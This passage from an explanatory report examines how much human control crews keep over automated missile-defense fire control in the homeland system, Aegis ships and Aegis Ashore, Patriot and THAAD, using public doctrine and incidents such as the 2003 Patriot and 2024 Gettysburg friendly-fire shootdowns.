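Once the status is free, fire control tries to identify the reentry vehicle before launching, and it can wait as long as a later launch would still reach the target. Waiting also gives the missile more time to release decoys.

Shortly before launch, fire control sends linked instructions to the radars, communications terminals, and interceptor. These specify what measurements the radars need to take and when the terminals need to contact the kill vehicle, and they give the interceptor its targeting data. The interceptor launches with enough information to reach the warhead, and later updates improve its aim.

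After the booster burns out, the kill vehicle separates and sights on stars to check its position. It then turns to receive a first update from the ground and reports its condition. After correcting its course, it receives a second update but sends no reply. Because the flight covers a long distance, the ground terminals have to be spread over a wide area so that at least one has a clear line of sight.

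Once the kill vehicle is close enough to detect the cluster of objects, it chooses its target without human approval, though a person approved the engagement of the missile. No operator, even one who handled permission perfectly, can correct a kill vehicle that picks the wrong object in its last seconds of flight. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, found in its fiscal 2024 report, *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, that the system has demonstrated that it can defeat a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures, when the full network of sensors supports it. That finding does not cover large attacks or sophisticated decoys.

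### Preset plans

The number of interceptors assigned to each incoming missile depends mainly on settings that the U.S. Army calls defense strategies and execution plans. Planners prepare several in advance, each for a likely sequence of events, and crews select the one that best fits the commander's intent.

A plan contains four kinds of instruction. The defended area defines which impact points matter. A set of values, including cut-offs, thresholds and the categories of defended assets, determines how many interceptors to allocate to a threat. Mission constraints refine that allocation and how the engagement proceeds. The reserve keeps some interceptors unavailable.

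The real numbers are secret, but a hypothetical plan shows how the settings work together. Suppose all 44 interceptors are ready, the plan assigns four to each missile, and the commander wants to keep eight in reserve. The system can then engage (44 − 8) ÷ 4 = 9 missiles without a change to the settings. If three missiles come, it allocates 12 interceptors and has 24 left, plus the reserve. It would assign none to a tenth missile in a single attack unless the crew released the reserve or assigned fewer interceptors to the other missiles. With two interceptors assigned to each missile, the same inventory would cover 18 missiles, but each would be more likely to get through.

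The Army says it fixes a minimum number of interceptors in advance because there is little time during an attack and the interceptors cannot move from their silos. According to the Arms Control Association, the first test of two interceptors against one intercontinental target took place in March 2019. The association expects that the United States would also fire several interceptors at each missile in a real attack.

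As of 2020, by the Arms Control Association's tally, 20 interceptors carried the oldest of three versions of the kill vehicle, 16 carried a newer one and eight carried the newest. Mixing versions would make it less likely that every interceptor sent at a missile had the same flaw. The Army's public description of the plans refers only to the number of interceptors, so it does not show whether the software mixes versions.

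### Management by exception

The U.S. Army writes that the fire control system "was designed to operate autonomously". To keep people involved, the Army adopted management by exception, in which the software carries out the plan and operators intervene only where the result would differ from what the commander wants.

Operators can turn the execution of engagements on and off. They can also raise or lower the number of interceptors for one missile, move interceptors in or out of the reserve, end an engagement, change the defended area or switch to another plan. These changes need prior authorization or have to follow the commander's existing guidance. For some changes, the crew makes a recommendation and waits for approval.

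The hypothetical plan with four interceptors per missile shows when a crew might use these powers.

- Intelligence suggests that a second wave is coming. The software allocates interceptors only against missiles it can see, so it would not save any for the second wave beyond the preset reserve. The crew could recommend assigning three to each missile in the first wave instead of four.
- Better radar data shows that one of the supposed warheads is a spent rocket stage. The crew could end that engagement and save four interceptors, provided that they had not launched.
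- One track splits into two objects that both look like warheads. The crew has to make sure that the software treats them correctly and that enough interceptors go to each. It also has to know whether the existing permission covers the second object, since the release authority grants permission for each threat separately. The rules need to answer that question before an attack, because a second request could use up time the crew does not have.

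Before permission to engage is given, an interceptor stays in its silo unless the crew acts. Afterwards, the software launches the planned number of interceptors unless somebody intervenes. People are therefore in the loop for the decision to engage a missile and mostly on the loop for the number and timing of the shots. The Army's term, "human-in-control", covers both without distinguishing them.

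The longer the software waits to launch after receiving permission, the more time the crew has to supervise it. In the earlier intercontinental example, the interceptor had to launch by 900 seconds. If permission came at 400 seconds and the software launched at 700, the crew would have five minutes to notice a problem and change the plan. If permission came at 880 seconds, the crew would have at most 20 seconds. A slow decision higher in the chain of command therefore leaves the crew less time to check how the software carries it out.

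Management by exception also reflects the U.S. Army's view that no single commander can direct the whole missile defense battle in real time. The Army reserves permission to engage for one authority but leaves execution to the crews, because directing each step from a higher headquarters would cause delays. A distant commander can judge from a few facts whether to shoot at a missile, but supervising the allocation and launch of a dozen interceptors requires somebody at a console.

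### The homeland chain of authority

The weapons release authority gives permission to fire to the missile defense officer, who passes it to the crew director in Colorado. The director ensures that the crew in Alaska begins the engagement. Requests for permission follow the same chain in reverse. A regional air defense may have several levels between the senior commander and the battery, but here one officer connects the release authority to the crew.

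Public doctrine is less clear about who the weapons release authority is. The Army's descriptions of an engagement refer to this person by title. In one passage of the 2019 manual, the missile defense officer relays directions on weapons control from the commander of Northern Command. In another, the same officer relays permission from the release authority. Together, these passages suggest that the commander normally holds the authority or speaks for the person who does. But a passage on keeping leaders informed about the remaining interceptors lists the commander and the release authority separately. That would make sense if someone above the commander could hold the authority, or if a deputy could hold it when the commander is out of reach.

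The authority ultimately comes from the President, but the President may not take part in the decision during an attack because some of the guidance is given beforehand. The U.S. Army refers to "Presidential guidance" and to firing guidance that the Secretary of Defense or someone at that level has approved in advance. Crews use this guidance when they reallocate interceptors during the battle.

Approving firing guidance in advance is different from approving a launch in advance. A rule might direct crews to fire four interceptors at each missile bound for a city, but someone would still have to permit them to engage a particular missile. Guidance that also allowed the crew to fire on its own judgment in some circumstances would be pre-delegation. The Army's public procedures don't describe such an arrangement, but they do allow the President or the Secretary of Defense to issue directives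 that override the standing rules of engagement, including ones on weapons free, so exceptions are possible in a crisis.

Most of the soldiers at the consoles belong to the National Guard, which normally answers to state governors. They come under federal command when they enter the operational site or when the federal chain of command orders it, and return to state status when they leave. Governors and their senior Guard officers therefore have no say in an engagement. The brigade and battalion commanders hold both federal and state positions, but the federal mission takes precedence over anything a state asks of them.

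### The move to Northern Command and later changes

Until 2023, the brigade and its battalion belonged to U.S. Strategic Command, which mainly handles nuclear deterrence. According to the 2019 manual, Strategic Command had day-to-day operational control of the crews, and Northern Command took control for combat.

U.S. Northern Command announced it would take over both units on October 1, 2023, as part of a Pentagon effort to simplify responsibility for missile defense. General Glen VanHerck, its commander, said the mission had not changed. Colonel Joseph Paladino, who led the brigade, said the move provided unity of command. The Space and Missile Defense Command, which already oversaw the Army's part of the mission, became Northern Command's Army headquarters for the system.

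The reassignment probably made little difference to the firing sequence, since Northern Command already directed homeland engagements. It should matter more in the long periods without an attack, because the same commander now has authority over the crews and writes the criteria they practice.

The software also continues to change. DVIDS's *As space, missile defense tech evolves, warrant officers remain Army's 'honest brokers'*, a military news report, describes how technical specialists in the brigade advise its leaders on current and future fire control software and prepare operators to use it. These specialists are well placed to notice when an update changes how the system responds to a commander's preset plan.

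The Heritage Foundation's *2026 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2026) still estimated the number of interceptors at 44. Their planned successor, Lockheed Martin's Next Generation Interceptor, fell 18 months behind schedule because of motor problems but has since passed two important tests (Novelly, *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says*, August 2026). In December 2024 Congress directed the Pentagon to build a third interceptor site, on the East Coast, by 2031. The new site would probably need its own soldiers at the safety switches, as Vandenberg does, but permission to fire could follow the same path as before.

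Golden Dome could change that path because it may add other kinds of interceptors to homeland defense. In *US Army support for Golden Dome missile shield takes shape*, Seck (2026) reports that an Army official confirmed an air defense unit is "earmarked" to support the project. If the unit will fire at missiles bound for the United States, Northern Command will have to decide whether the unit's crews must also ask permission to engage each missile. A battery that engages a warhead in the warhead's last minute of flight would have far less time to ask than the crews in Colorado and Alaska.

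## Aegis ships and Aegis Ashore

Homeland defense crews choose among plans that others have prepared, whereas the crew of an Aegis ship writes many of the software's rules itself, and the captain decides when to switch them on. The rules must cover aircraft, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles, which may all be in the air at once.

### Doctrine statements

The Navy calls each of these rules a doctrine statement, though it has little to do with the doctrine in published manuals. A statement lists conditions and an automatic response to any target that meets them. According to *Fire Control Systems*, part of a Navy training text, operators use statements to control the radar, the weapons control system, and Command and Decision, the program that evaluates targets and selects responses. A statement can therefore govern which tracks the ship reports, how it identifies them, and which ones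 it engages.

A hypothetical statement might order automatic fire at any track that is closing on the ship at an altitude below 1,000 meters, flies faster than 250 meters per second and does not identify itself as friendly. A cruise missile approaching at 280 meters per second would meet these conditions, but a friendly jet with a broken identification transmitter, coming in to land at 200 meters per second, would not. If the pilot sped up to 260, the software would fire at the jet. The crew could exclude the corridor that returning jets use, but the software would then not fire automatically at a missile in that corridor either.

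Scharre (2018) described in *Army of None* how crews prepare these rules, based on a visit to the Navy's Aegis school in Dahlgren, Virginia. Months before a deployment, a board of the ship's officers and senior enlisted sailors drafts rules for the expected missions and threats, and the captain approves them. The crew groups some into packages, including one kind for when operators can evaluate each threat and another for attacks too large for them to handle. Captain Pete Galluch, who commanded the school, said he would set up the second kind so that one button activated everything.

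When statements are grouped, two can cover the same track. If one requires a person's approval before firing at aircraft and another triggers automatic fire at anything low and fast, the crew needs to know what will happen to a low, fast aircraft. Galluch's crews tested such overlaps beforehand. On reaching their operating area, they also activated the statements with the weapons disabled, to see whether local traffic would trigger a launch. Crews cannot learn from that test how the statements will work in conditions that first arise in battle, such as a failure of the identification equipment.

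### From manual fire to Auto-Special

For engagements, Scharre lists four settings.

| Setting | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Displays the tracks and carries out commands | Selects the target, works through the firing solution and fires |
| Semi-Auto | Produces part of the firing solution | Decides whether to fire and launches |
| Auto SM | Handles more of the engagement | Must still act before a launch |
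| Auto-Special | Fires at any threat that meets the statement's conditions | Can intervene to stop it |

Despite its name, Auto SM keeps a human in the loop, and only Auto-Special puts one on the loop. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for combat system manuals, uses the broader terms manual, semiautomatic and automatic, so the finer division relies on Scharre's account. Different doctrine statements can apply different settings at once, such as Auto SM for aircraft and Auto-Special for cruise missiles.

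Galluch's sailors demonstrated each setting against simulated targets. A manual shot took well under a minute from start to launch, and a Semi-Auto shot took less than half as long. In Auto-Special, the launch came within a few seconds.

These differences matter most when several missiles arrive together. A radar 15 meters above the sea can first detect a missile flying at five meters when it is about 25 kilometers away. At 300 meters per second, the missile arrives a little over 80 seconds later. Suppose a crew engages four such missiles one after another, and each shot takes 40 seconds in manual, 15 in Semi-Auto and five in Auto-Special. In manual, the crew launches the second interceptor as the missiles reach the ship. In Semi-Auto, it launches the fourth when the missiles are about seven kilometers away. In Auto-Special, the ship launches all four within 20 seconds.

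A real crew would share the work, but Galluch said the watch was only ten or twelve people, who might also be directing fighters, launching a helicopter and fighting off small boats. He wanted a person in the loop as much as possible and thought manual control worked well against one or two threats. He was comfortable sailing for months with no doctrine statement active, as long as tested ones were ready.

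Rich Calabrese of Lockheed Martin, which develops Aegis, put more weight on automation in The War Zone's *Everything You Ever Wanted To Know About The Navy's Ever-Evolving Aegis Combat System*. He said Aegis could in theory operate fully autonomously, and that crews choose how far to trust it. Newer software shows operators probabilities and reasons for its choices so that they can veto one, but he thought they increasingly had no time to do more. His company has an interest in selling automation, but a large attack would leave crews little time for each decision, which supports his view.

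### The key that stops a launch

The Fire Inhibit Switch, a hardware switch, can stop a launch in any of these settings. No current can reach the ship's weapons to launch them unless somebody inserts a key and turns it until the switch's light changes from red to green.

At Dahlgren, the tactical action officer, who leads the watch in the ship's combat information center, kept the key at red even with Auto-Special active. He turned it to green on Galluch's order, the software fired, and he immediately turned it back to red. Scharre took this as evidence that Aegis crews do not surrender their judgment to the software.

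Used this way, the key is a form of approval, but it covers every weapon at once. If a missile and an airliner both meet a statement's conditions, turning the key to green exposes both to attack. Leaving it at red protects the airliner but leaves the ship open to the missile. To spare only one of them, the crew must cancel the engagement of that track. Turning the key back has no effect on an interceptor that has already launched, but the crew can destroy it in flight with a separate command, which worked within seconds in the simulation.

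### An SM-3 engagement step by step

A ballistic missile bound for a city allows a slower, more calculated engagement. *Overview of the Fire Control Loop Process for Aegis LEAP Intercept* (Landis, 2001) describes the engagement sequence for early tests of the SM-3, in which a cruiser off Hawaii was to hit a single target missile above the atmosphere. Ships now carry newer software and interceptors, so the times are out of date, but they show how the steps fit together. The times after launch in the table are sums of Landis's figures for each phase of the flight.

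| Seconds after the target's launch | What the software and interceptor do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0–79 | The radar searches near the launch point, then tracks the target, whose engine stops at 63 seconds | Set the area to defend before the test |
| About 79 | Command and Decision projects the target's path to its impact point and, if that lies in the area, sends an engagement order to weapons control | Watch |
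| 79–359 | Weapons control refines the track and calculates when to launch | Enter the altitude at which the interceptor should hit |
| About 359 | Weapons control prepares the interceptor and prompts an operator | Launch it |
| 359–477 | The ship guides the interceptor through the atmosphere, then sends it target data so that it can guide itself | Watch |
| 477–501 | The kill vehicle separates, finds the target with an infrared sensor and steers into it | Watch |

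In this sequence, the "engagement order" is a message from one program to another. In the test, the software based the order only on the predicted impact point. A ship in combat must also work out whether its interceptor can reach the missile in time. The human decision came 280 seconds after the order, when the operator launched.

Weapons control finds the launch time by looking up how long the interceptor needs to reach the chosen meeting point. In the test, the interceptor needed about 142 seconds and the target would reach the point at about 501 seconds, so the interceptor had to launch at 359 seconds. Because the intercept was planned for the target's descent, a higher meeting point would generally have required an earlier launch, so the operator who entered the altitude also affected how much time remained to call off the shot. If the launch came late, the target would fall past the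 chosen altitude before the interceptor arrived. Weapons control would then need a lower meeting point, but the SM-3 cannot intercept a missile that has reentered the atmosphere.

The test's geometry allowed a long wait of 280 seconds. A captain who wanted two shots at the target could launch earlier or fire a salvo. In September 2013, USS Lake Erie fired two SM-3s at one target for the first time, and the first missile hit, according to the Missile Defense Agency's *Aegis Ballistic Missile Defense*.

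After launch, the quality of the ship's track matters more than anything an operator can do. The kill vehicle separates before its own sensor has seen the target, so the ship's data must point it accurately enough to bring the target into the sensor's view. The kill vehicle can then correct only a limited error.

### How this differs from defending the ship

When a cruise missile is heading for the ship, the crew usually wants to fire as soon as it can. The interceptor meets the target in the atmosphere, where it can steer throughout its flight, and its warhead explodes near the target, so it does not need a direct hit. Launching quickly therefore matters more than launching at an exact time, which is why Auto-Special suits these engagements.

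To stop a ballistic missile aimed at land, an SM-3 has to collide with it in space, where the interceptor's third stage can change course only while its motor burns. Launching immediately may therefore be worse than launching at the calculated moment. In the sequence Landis describes, the software supplied the timing and a person pressed the button. Scharre's example of a target for Auto-Special is a cruise missile, so neither account shows crews letting the software launch an SM-3 without a person's command.

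Air defense and ballistic missile defense also compete for the same radar. According to Calabrese, ships long ran a separate computer program for each, and crews had to switch between them. Aegis Baseline 9 allows both at once. Its planning tool divides the radar's capacity according to the ship's position, mission and priorities, so a captain protecting a distant city has to decide how much of that capacity the ship can spare from its own defense.

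### What the captain may decide

According to Scharre, only the captain may activate weapons doctrine. The captain can delegate that power to the tactical action officer, but only in writing, so that someone awake holds it while the captain sleeps. *Battle Orders*, a Navy training slide for officers archived by the Federation of American Scientists, advises captains to state in their orders how much latitude the tactical action officer has to release weapons.

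A captain's authority depends on what the ship is defending, and no captain needs permission to defend the ship itself. The Federation of American Scientists' slide *Fighting Doctrine* quotes Navy guidance that captains should take the initiative and inform superiors of the results. The slide's notes contrast this with an earlier emphasis on keeping superiors informed along the way.

The captain of an Aegis ship needs the theater commander's authority to fire at a ballistic missile headed for an allied port. If the commander has not already delegated that authority under command by negation, the captain must ask for it. When the ship is only tracking a missile headed for the United States, the captain has no part in the decision to fire.

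A doctrine statement is a kind of pre-delegation because it passes some of the captain's authority to the software, and the captain cannot properly delegate more than he or she holds. Suppose the theater commander allows a ship to fire up to eight SM-3s at missiles that will land on a particular port, but reserves the decision on every other shot in defense of the shore. The captain can activate a statement that prepares engagements of missiles bound for the port, and can authorize the tactical action officer in writing to launch. If a missile is heading for the next city along the coast, the software may produce an equally good firing solution, but the officer must ask for permission to fire. If the commander withdraws the order, someone aboard must also deactivate the statement.

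Unlike a distant commander who writes such permissions, a captain is aboard to see how the rules work and can change them. Scharre argued that Aegis automation therefore captures the intent of the person responsible for the ship. But a former destroyer captain told Ziezulewicz (2025), in *Red Sea Attacks Are Testing Combat Information Centers Aboard U.S. Navy Warships*, that it would take a miracle to keep one team together from basic training through deployment. Some of the sailors on watch in a battle may therefore never have practiced with the statements they are using.

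### The same software on land

American sailors also operate the Aegis Ashore sites in Romania and Poland from buildings that resemble a destroyer's superstructure. Since the equipment is nearly the same, the SM-3 engagement sequence should run as it does at sea.

Aegis Ashore's fixed location simplifies weapons control and planning. On a ship, weapons control has to correct every radar measurement for the ship's motion, and the area the interceptors can protect moves with the ship. Planners for a site on land can work out in advance which cities it can defend against missiles from which launch points. An enemy can make the same calculations, and the site cannot move to change the results.

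The crew on land also has fewer competing tasks. Galluch's case for automatic fire rested on a small watch overwhelmed by boats, helicopters and cruise missiles. A land site has no boats to fight off, and the SM-3 cannot hit aircraft or cruise missiles. A site with only SM-3s in its launchers would have nothing to fire under an Auto-Special statement written for cruise missiles and would depend on other units to protect it from them.

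The sites also need delegated authority more than ships do, because almost every missile they could intercept would be aimed at something other than the site itself. Because the sites protect NATO territory, the alliance helps decide when they may fire.

### Evidence from the Red Sea

Starting in October 2023, American warships in the Red Sea shot down drones and missiles that Houthi forces launched from Yemen. Bradley Martin, a retired surface warfare officer, told Ziezulewicz in January 2025 that the ships had fought far more engagements in a year than the Navy had in the previous 50, and had handled most of them correctly.

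The published accounts do not establish whether or how often crews used Auto-Special. Holmes, an analyst, told Military Times that the Navy had been "pretty cagey" about operations and that he had no idea which doctrine its ships were following (*What the Navy is learning from its fight in the Red Sea*, 2024). He used "doctrine" broadly, to include how many interceptors to fire at each target.

The officers who spoke to Ziezulewicz described a lot of manual checking. Someone selects an unknown track, compares its speed, height and heading with what a friendly jet would do, and interrogates it again if the system might have confused it with another object nearby. The former destroyer captain said this was hard with a couple of aircraft and very hard with 15 aircraft, missiles and drones together. Another officer said missiles from Yemen were easy to recognize by their origin and speed, while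 drones behaved like airplanes. Automatic rules are therefore probably safer against missiles than against drones.

Speed alone can mislead, though. Dust and atmospheric conditions produced false tracks that appeared to approach a ship at 780 knots, about 400 meters per second, and then vanished. A statement based only on speed and closing course might cause the ship to fire at one, and a crew that has dismissed many of them might also dismiss a real missile. The remedy is to adjust the radar's settings for the exact place and weather. The captain of the destroyer USS Carney credited technicians ashore with helping his crew use and adapt Aegis during the fighting (Fabey, *US destroyer commanding officer touts reach-back support for Aegis operations in Red Sea*, 2024).

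The most detailed evidence comes from a mistaken engagement on the night of December 21, 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two SM-2 interceptors at two American F/A-18 jets returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman. The crew of one jet ejected and the jet was lost. The other interceptor passed a plane's length or two behind the second jet. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the data link between ships and aircraft had failed for about three hours that evening, the strike group had left faults in the identification equipment largely unaddressed, and observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had landed.

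The jets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown", and the team took them for anti-ship cruise missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). The Navy later spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis. It also blamed poor joint training and the cruiser's lack of "forceful backup", meaning that nobody challenged the mistake firmly enough. Investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was neither reasonable nor prudent given the information he had, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025).

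Press accounts of the investigation do not name the setting in use, but the focus on the captain's decision suggests that a person ordered the shots. If so, human approval did not prevent the error, because the people giving it relied on the faulty picture the software displayed. Scharre wrote in 2018 that no similar accident had occurred on an Aegis ship since the USS Vincennes shootdown of 1988, and he credited the crews' tight control over their weapons. That control worked less well when crews had bad information and little practice together.

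The ability to stop an interceptor in flight didn't help either. After someone said "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, the battle watch captain gave no order to cancel the engagement or hold fire for almost five minutes. By then, both interceptors had finished their flights.

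## Patriot and THAAD

Patriot crews have less precise control over automatic fire than Aegis crews, who write many of their own rules for it. Patriot crews mostly choose between a mode in which the software waits for a person and one in which it does not. The best-documented failure of this arrangement is the loss of a U.S. Navy jet over Iraq in 2003, which Hawley (2017) describes in *Patriot Wars*. Hawley is an Army engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s and led the effort to improve its operators' vigilance after the war.

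### Who sits at the consoles

A Patriot battery has a radar, up to eight launchers and a truck-mounted shelter called the engagement control station. According to the U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), the shelter is the only part of the battery that soldiers staff during an air battle. An officer and an enlisted operator sit at two consoles, and a third soldier handles communications.

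The battalion's command post, the information and coordination central, is a similar shelter whose crew supervises up to six batteries. It has no direct link to a radar or launcher, so the crew can fire only through a battery.

| Post | Person | Part in an engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | Tactical control officer | Identifies targets and decides whether to engage |
| Battery | Tactical control assistant | Helps with identification and fires the interceptor |
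| Battalion | Tactical director | Supervises the batteries and discusses identification with the brigade |
| Battalion | Tactical director assistant | Handles engagement orders with the brigade |

*Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study* (Bertuccelli, 2004), a set of MIT student slides, describes the division of work in the battery based on a newspaper interview. The U.S. Army's *Patriot Air Defense System*, a manual chapter from before 2006, describes the battalion's part. The tactical directors at brigade and battalion use one voice line for identification, and their assistants use another for engagements. A director may therefore still be asking what a track is while the assistant at the next console hears an order about it, so the two must keep each other informed.

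The battalion steps in to prevent forbidden engagements instead of trying to direct every shot. The U.S. Army's *FM 44-85*, *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* (1997), calls this method management by exception. Under the manual, Patriot units were also to expect tight central control whenever friendly air forces held air superiority, as they did over Iraq in 2003.

### Semi-automatic and automatic mode

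The crew selects the mode, but the unit's standing procedures determine which one it should select.

| Step | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting and tracking | Radar and software | Radar and software |
| Identifying | Software labels the track, and the crew can check it against other information | The same, but the software does not wait for the crew to finish |
| Ranking targets | Software ranks the threats and displays them | Software ranks the threats and displays them |
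| Deciding to fire | Software waits for an operator's command | Software engages unless an operator stops it |
| Choosing a launcher and launching | Software | Software |
| Interceptor in flight | The crew can abort it | The crew can abort it |

The modes differ only in whether the software needs a command to fire. Before launch, the crew sees the same tracks and can ask the same questions in either mode.

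In 1987, according to the U.S. Army, Patriot had a separate setting for identification, which could be automatic or manual. In a battery that combined automatic identification with semi-automatic engagement, an officer would have approved shots at targets that the software had labeled. That approval would have been a meaningful check only to the extent that the officer could question the label.

Bertuccelli gives rough times for the steps of an engagement. Detecting the launch takes about 20 seconds. The officer then needs 10 to 60 seconds to verify the launch, the expected impact point and the target's identity, and choosing a launcher and loading its data takes another 20. The total is 50 to 100 seconds, compared with a flight time of only three to four minutes for an Iraqi Al Samoud missile. Only the officer's check varies widely, so its length determines whether the shot is in time. In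 the earlier short-range example, the crew had 30 seconds to decide, which is enough for a ten-second check but not a 60-second one.

Automatic mode removes the wait for a crew's decision. Hawley, who is generally wary of automation, accepts that engaging a ballistic missile is too complex and too quick for a person to take part in each step. With aircraft, crews have more time and can much more easily mistake a friendly target for a hostile one, so they normally make the decision themselves. Hawley writes of batteries in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", which implies that crews can automate engagements of ballistic missiles without automating those of aircraft.

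Preparing for ballistic missiles affects how a Patriot battery deals with aircraft. A 1997 U.S. Army manual noted that the radar detects aircraft at shorter range when it is searching for ballistic missiles. The crew then has less time to identify the aircraft. When batteries were defending only against ballistic missiles, the manual allowed them to engage aircraft only if a higher authority directed it and doing so did not distract them from the missiles.

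### The Safeguard logic

Hawley asked an engineer at Patriot's main contractor where the rules for automatic mode had come from. The engineer said they were adapted from the engagement logic of Safeguard, the first operational American defense against ballistic missiles, which the Army deployed briefly in the 1970s. The account rests on that one answer, but Hawley worked on Patriot's development at the time and treats it as fact.

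Once Safeguard had permission to start, its computers controlled most of the battle. Hawley considers that design sensible for its purpose, which was to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Few friendly objects would have been there, and hesitating could have meant losing a city. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where a radar track is much more likely to be misidentified.

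Studies that Hawley worked on before Patriot entered service in 1984 supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft. The software was "brittle", meaning it was unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. The Army's first guidance told crews not to use the mode. The mode stayed in the system because its logic already existed and a mass Soviet attack might have required it.

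The Army changed its practice to defend against ballistic missiles. Upgrades from 1988 onward gave Patriot a limited ability to intercept them, and crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. Hawley reports anecdotes of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war. Because none ended in a shootdown, the Army came to trust the mode more than he thought it should. He says he urged caution in 1992, without success.

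His main criticism of the design is that automatic mode is "mostly an all-or-none operating mode". It has few "decision leverage points", his term for places where an operator can influence how the software handles an engagement without taking over from it.

Suppose two tracks appear in automatic mode. The radar has followed one steadily from a known launch area, while the other appeared suddenly halfway along its supposed path. An officer might want the software to fire at the first and ask before firing at the second, but on Hawley's description, it will engage both if both meet its criteria. The officer can stop the second engagement, but has to notice the track's sudden appearance before the interceptor leaves. Crews of other systems have finer controls. Homeland defense crews can change the number of interceptors for one missile, and an Aegis crew can write a rule that covers only one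 kind of target.

*Not by widgets alone*, an earlier article by Hawley (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), traces the problem to the system's design. Engineers automated every function they could and left the operators the rest, which was mainly to watch the software and override it when it was wrong.

More points of control would not always help. Against a large salvo, a crew that stopped to steer every engagement would let some missiles through. Hawley calls near-autonomous operation a clear requirement against a saturation attack, and he warns that operators who trust the software too little can limit its performance. His argument therefore supports finer control in the ordinary case, where one doubtful track appears and the crew has time to question it.

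### The F/A-18 on April 2, 2003

The Navy jet was the second friendly aircraft that American Patriot units shot down in the invasion of Iraq. The first was a British Tornado, shot down on March 23. Two days later, according to Bertuccelli, a Patriot radar illuminated an American F-16, which fired a missile at the radar, hurting nobody.

After the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units began keeping their launchers on standby. Hawley thinks commanders wanted a "second look" before the system fired. The batteries could stay in automatic mode, with the software tracking and ranking targets, but no missile could launch until someone made a launcher ready.

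The table shows what happens when the software has a track that it considers a hostile ballistic missile.

| Mode | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | Nothing launches | Nothing launches until an operator orders it |
| Automatic | Nothing launches | The software fires unless an operator stops it |

While the launchers were on standby, the batteries behaved the same in both modes, so the battalion could not have told from their behavior which mode the batteries were in.

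On April 2, the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. The tactical director at the battalion told the batteries, "Bring your launchers to ready." By Hawley's account, the director wanted only to prepare for a possible engagement. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles and the software already had a target, so the first launcher to become available fired.

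The interceptor was a PAC-3, which turns on its own seeker as it nears the target and destroys the target by colliding with it. The seeker was searching for a ballistic missile but detected the F/A-18 instead, and the interceptor steered into the aircraft, killing the pilot.

Hawley believes that the tactical director either didn't know the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have done what the director intended. The interceptor launched without anyone deciding to fire it, since the director did not think of the order as an order to fire and the batteries' crews did not need to press anything.

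His two accounts differ. In the 2011 article, he says that the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In the 2017 paper, he says that there was a false track and that the interceptor's seeker happened to find the jet. If the later version is right, better identification equipment on the jet might not have saved it, because the software had not mistaken the jet for anything. The 2011 article also says that the standby practice began after both shootdowns, which cannot be right for every unit if an order to leave standby caused the second one.

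An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not stopping the engagement after the launch. Hawley considered this hindsight, since the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them. To abort the interceptor, the director would have had to realize during its short flight that the order had launched it and that the track was false.

The Army later gave Patriot a control called Weapon Safe. According to Armed Forces Journal, it has the same effect as standby without its drawbacks and requires operators to explicitly consent to each engagement. A battery could then ready its launchers without permitting them to fire. Had such a control been in use, the tactical director's order should have been harmless.

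Weapon Safe gives the crew control over firing, but against ballistic missiles it also requires them to find time for a decision, which automatic mode was meant to avoid. If the crew releases the control because it expects an attack, the software can again fire without the crew's approval. The article presents Weapon Safe as a step back from full automation, but how much human control it adds depends on when commanders tell crews to use it.

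### Who could fire afterwards

Patriot units in the theater were under the Air Force's operational control. After the second shootdown, Hawley reports, the Air Force withdrew all their engagement authority, even in self-defense. A battery could fire only when the Air Force controlling authority specifically permitted it.

He says the rule covered ballistic missiles as well as aircraft. He objects that there is often too little time to make such a request against a ballistic missile, and that the decision in effect took Patriot "out of the fight". The earlier short-range example supports him, since reporting to two headquarters took longer than the crew had. The rule's drawbacks never became apparent, because no more ballistic missiles arrived and Patriot did not fire again in that invasion.

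In January 2017, Hawley wrote that similar restrictions were still in place and that the Air Force retained authority over every Patriot shot. Other evidence suggests that crews did not have to ask permission to fire at each ballistic missile. The joint manual published later that year recommended letting them fire on detection, and the Air Force's 2019 doctrine upheld the right of self-defense that the 2003 order had taken away.

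The defense of Al Udeid in June 2025 supports the same conclusion. Controlling the launchers there did not in itself give the lieutenant authority to fire, but the two minutes that General Caine described would have left little time to call an Air Force headquarters about each missile.

Most likely, the area air defense commander, usually an Air Force officer, still holds engagement authority and delegates it for ballistic missiles while controlling engagements of aircraft more tightly. Hawley may have been describing who held the authority, without meaning that crews had to request it every time. The total ban of 2003 therefore seems to have ended for ballistic missiles, at least at Al Udeid, where commanders were expecting an attack. The current rules in each theater are secret.

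The software has also changed since Hawley described it. By 2017 the Army had added oversight to the chain of engagement decisions and was teaching operators to question the system's classification of a track. Hawley reported, however, that tests of new software still produced errors like those of 2003. IBCS is now replacing the command posts where the 2003 errors happened.

### THAAD's fire control

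THAAD crews have a narrower task than Patriot crews. Their interceptor hits only ballistic missiles, at altitudes where there are few or no aircraft, so the software does not have to distinguish hostile aircraft from friendly ones.

The most detailed public description of THAAD is the U.S. Army's *Theater High Altitude Area Defense System*, a manual chapter written before the first battery entered service. The crew works in the tactical operations station, a vehicle-mounted shelter with two identical workstations. A second shelter, the launch control station, mainly handles communications despite its name. A battery normally has two pairs of these shelters, and one pair tracks the battle in case the other fails.

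Before an attack, the crew loads search settings for the radar, priorities among threats, and rules for what the radar should give up if it has too much to track. During the attack, the system works through the following steps:

1. The radar classifies each object, names the type of missile if it can, and marks it as a threat according to its predicted impact point.
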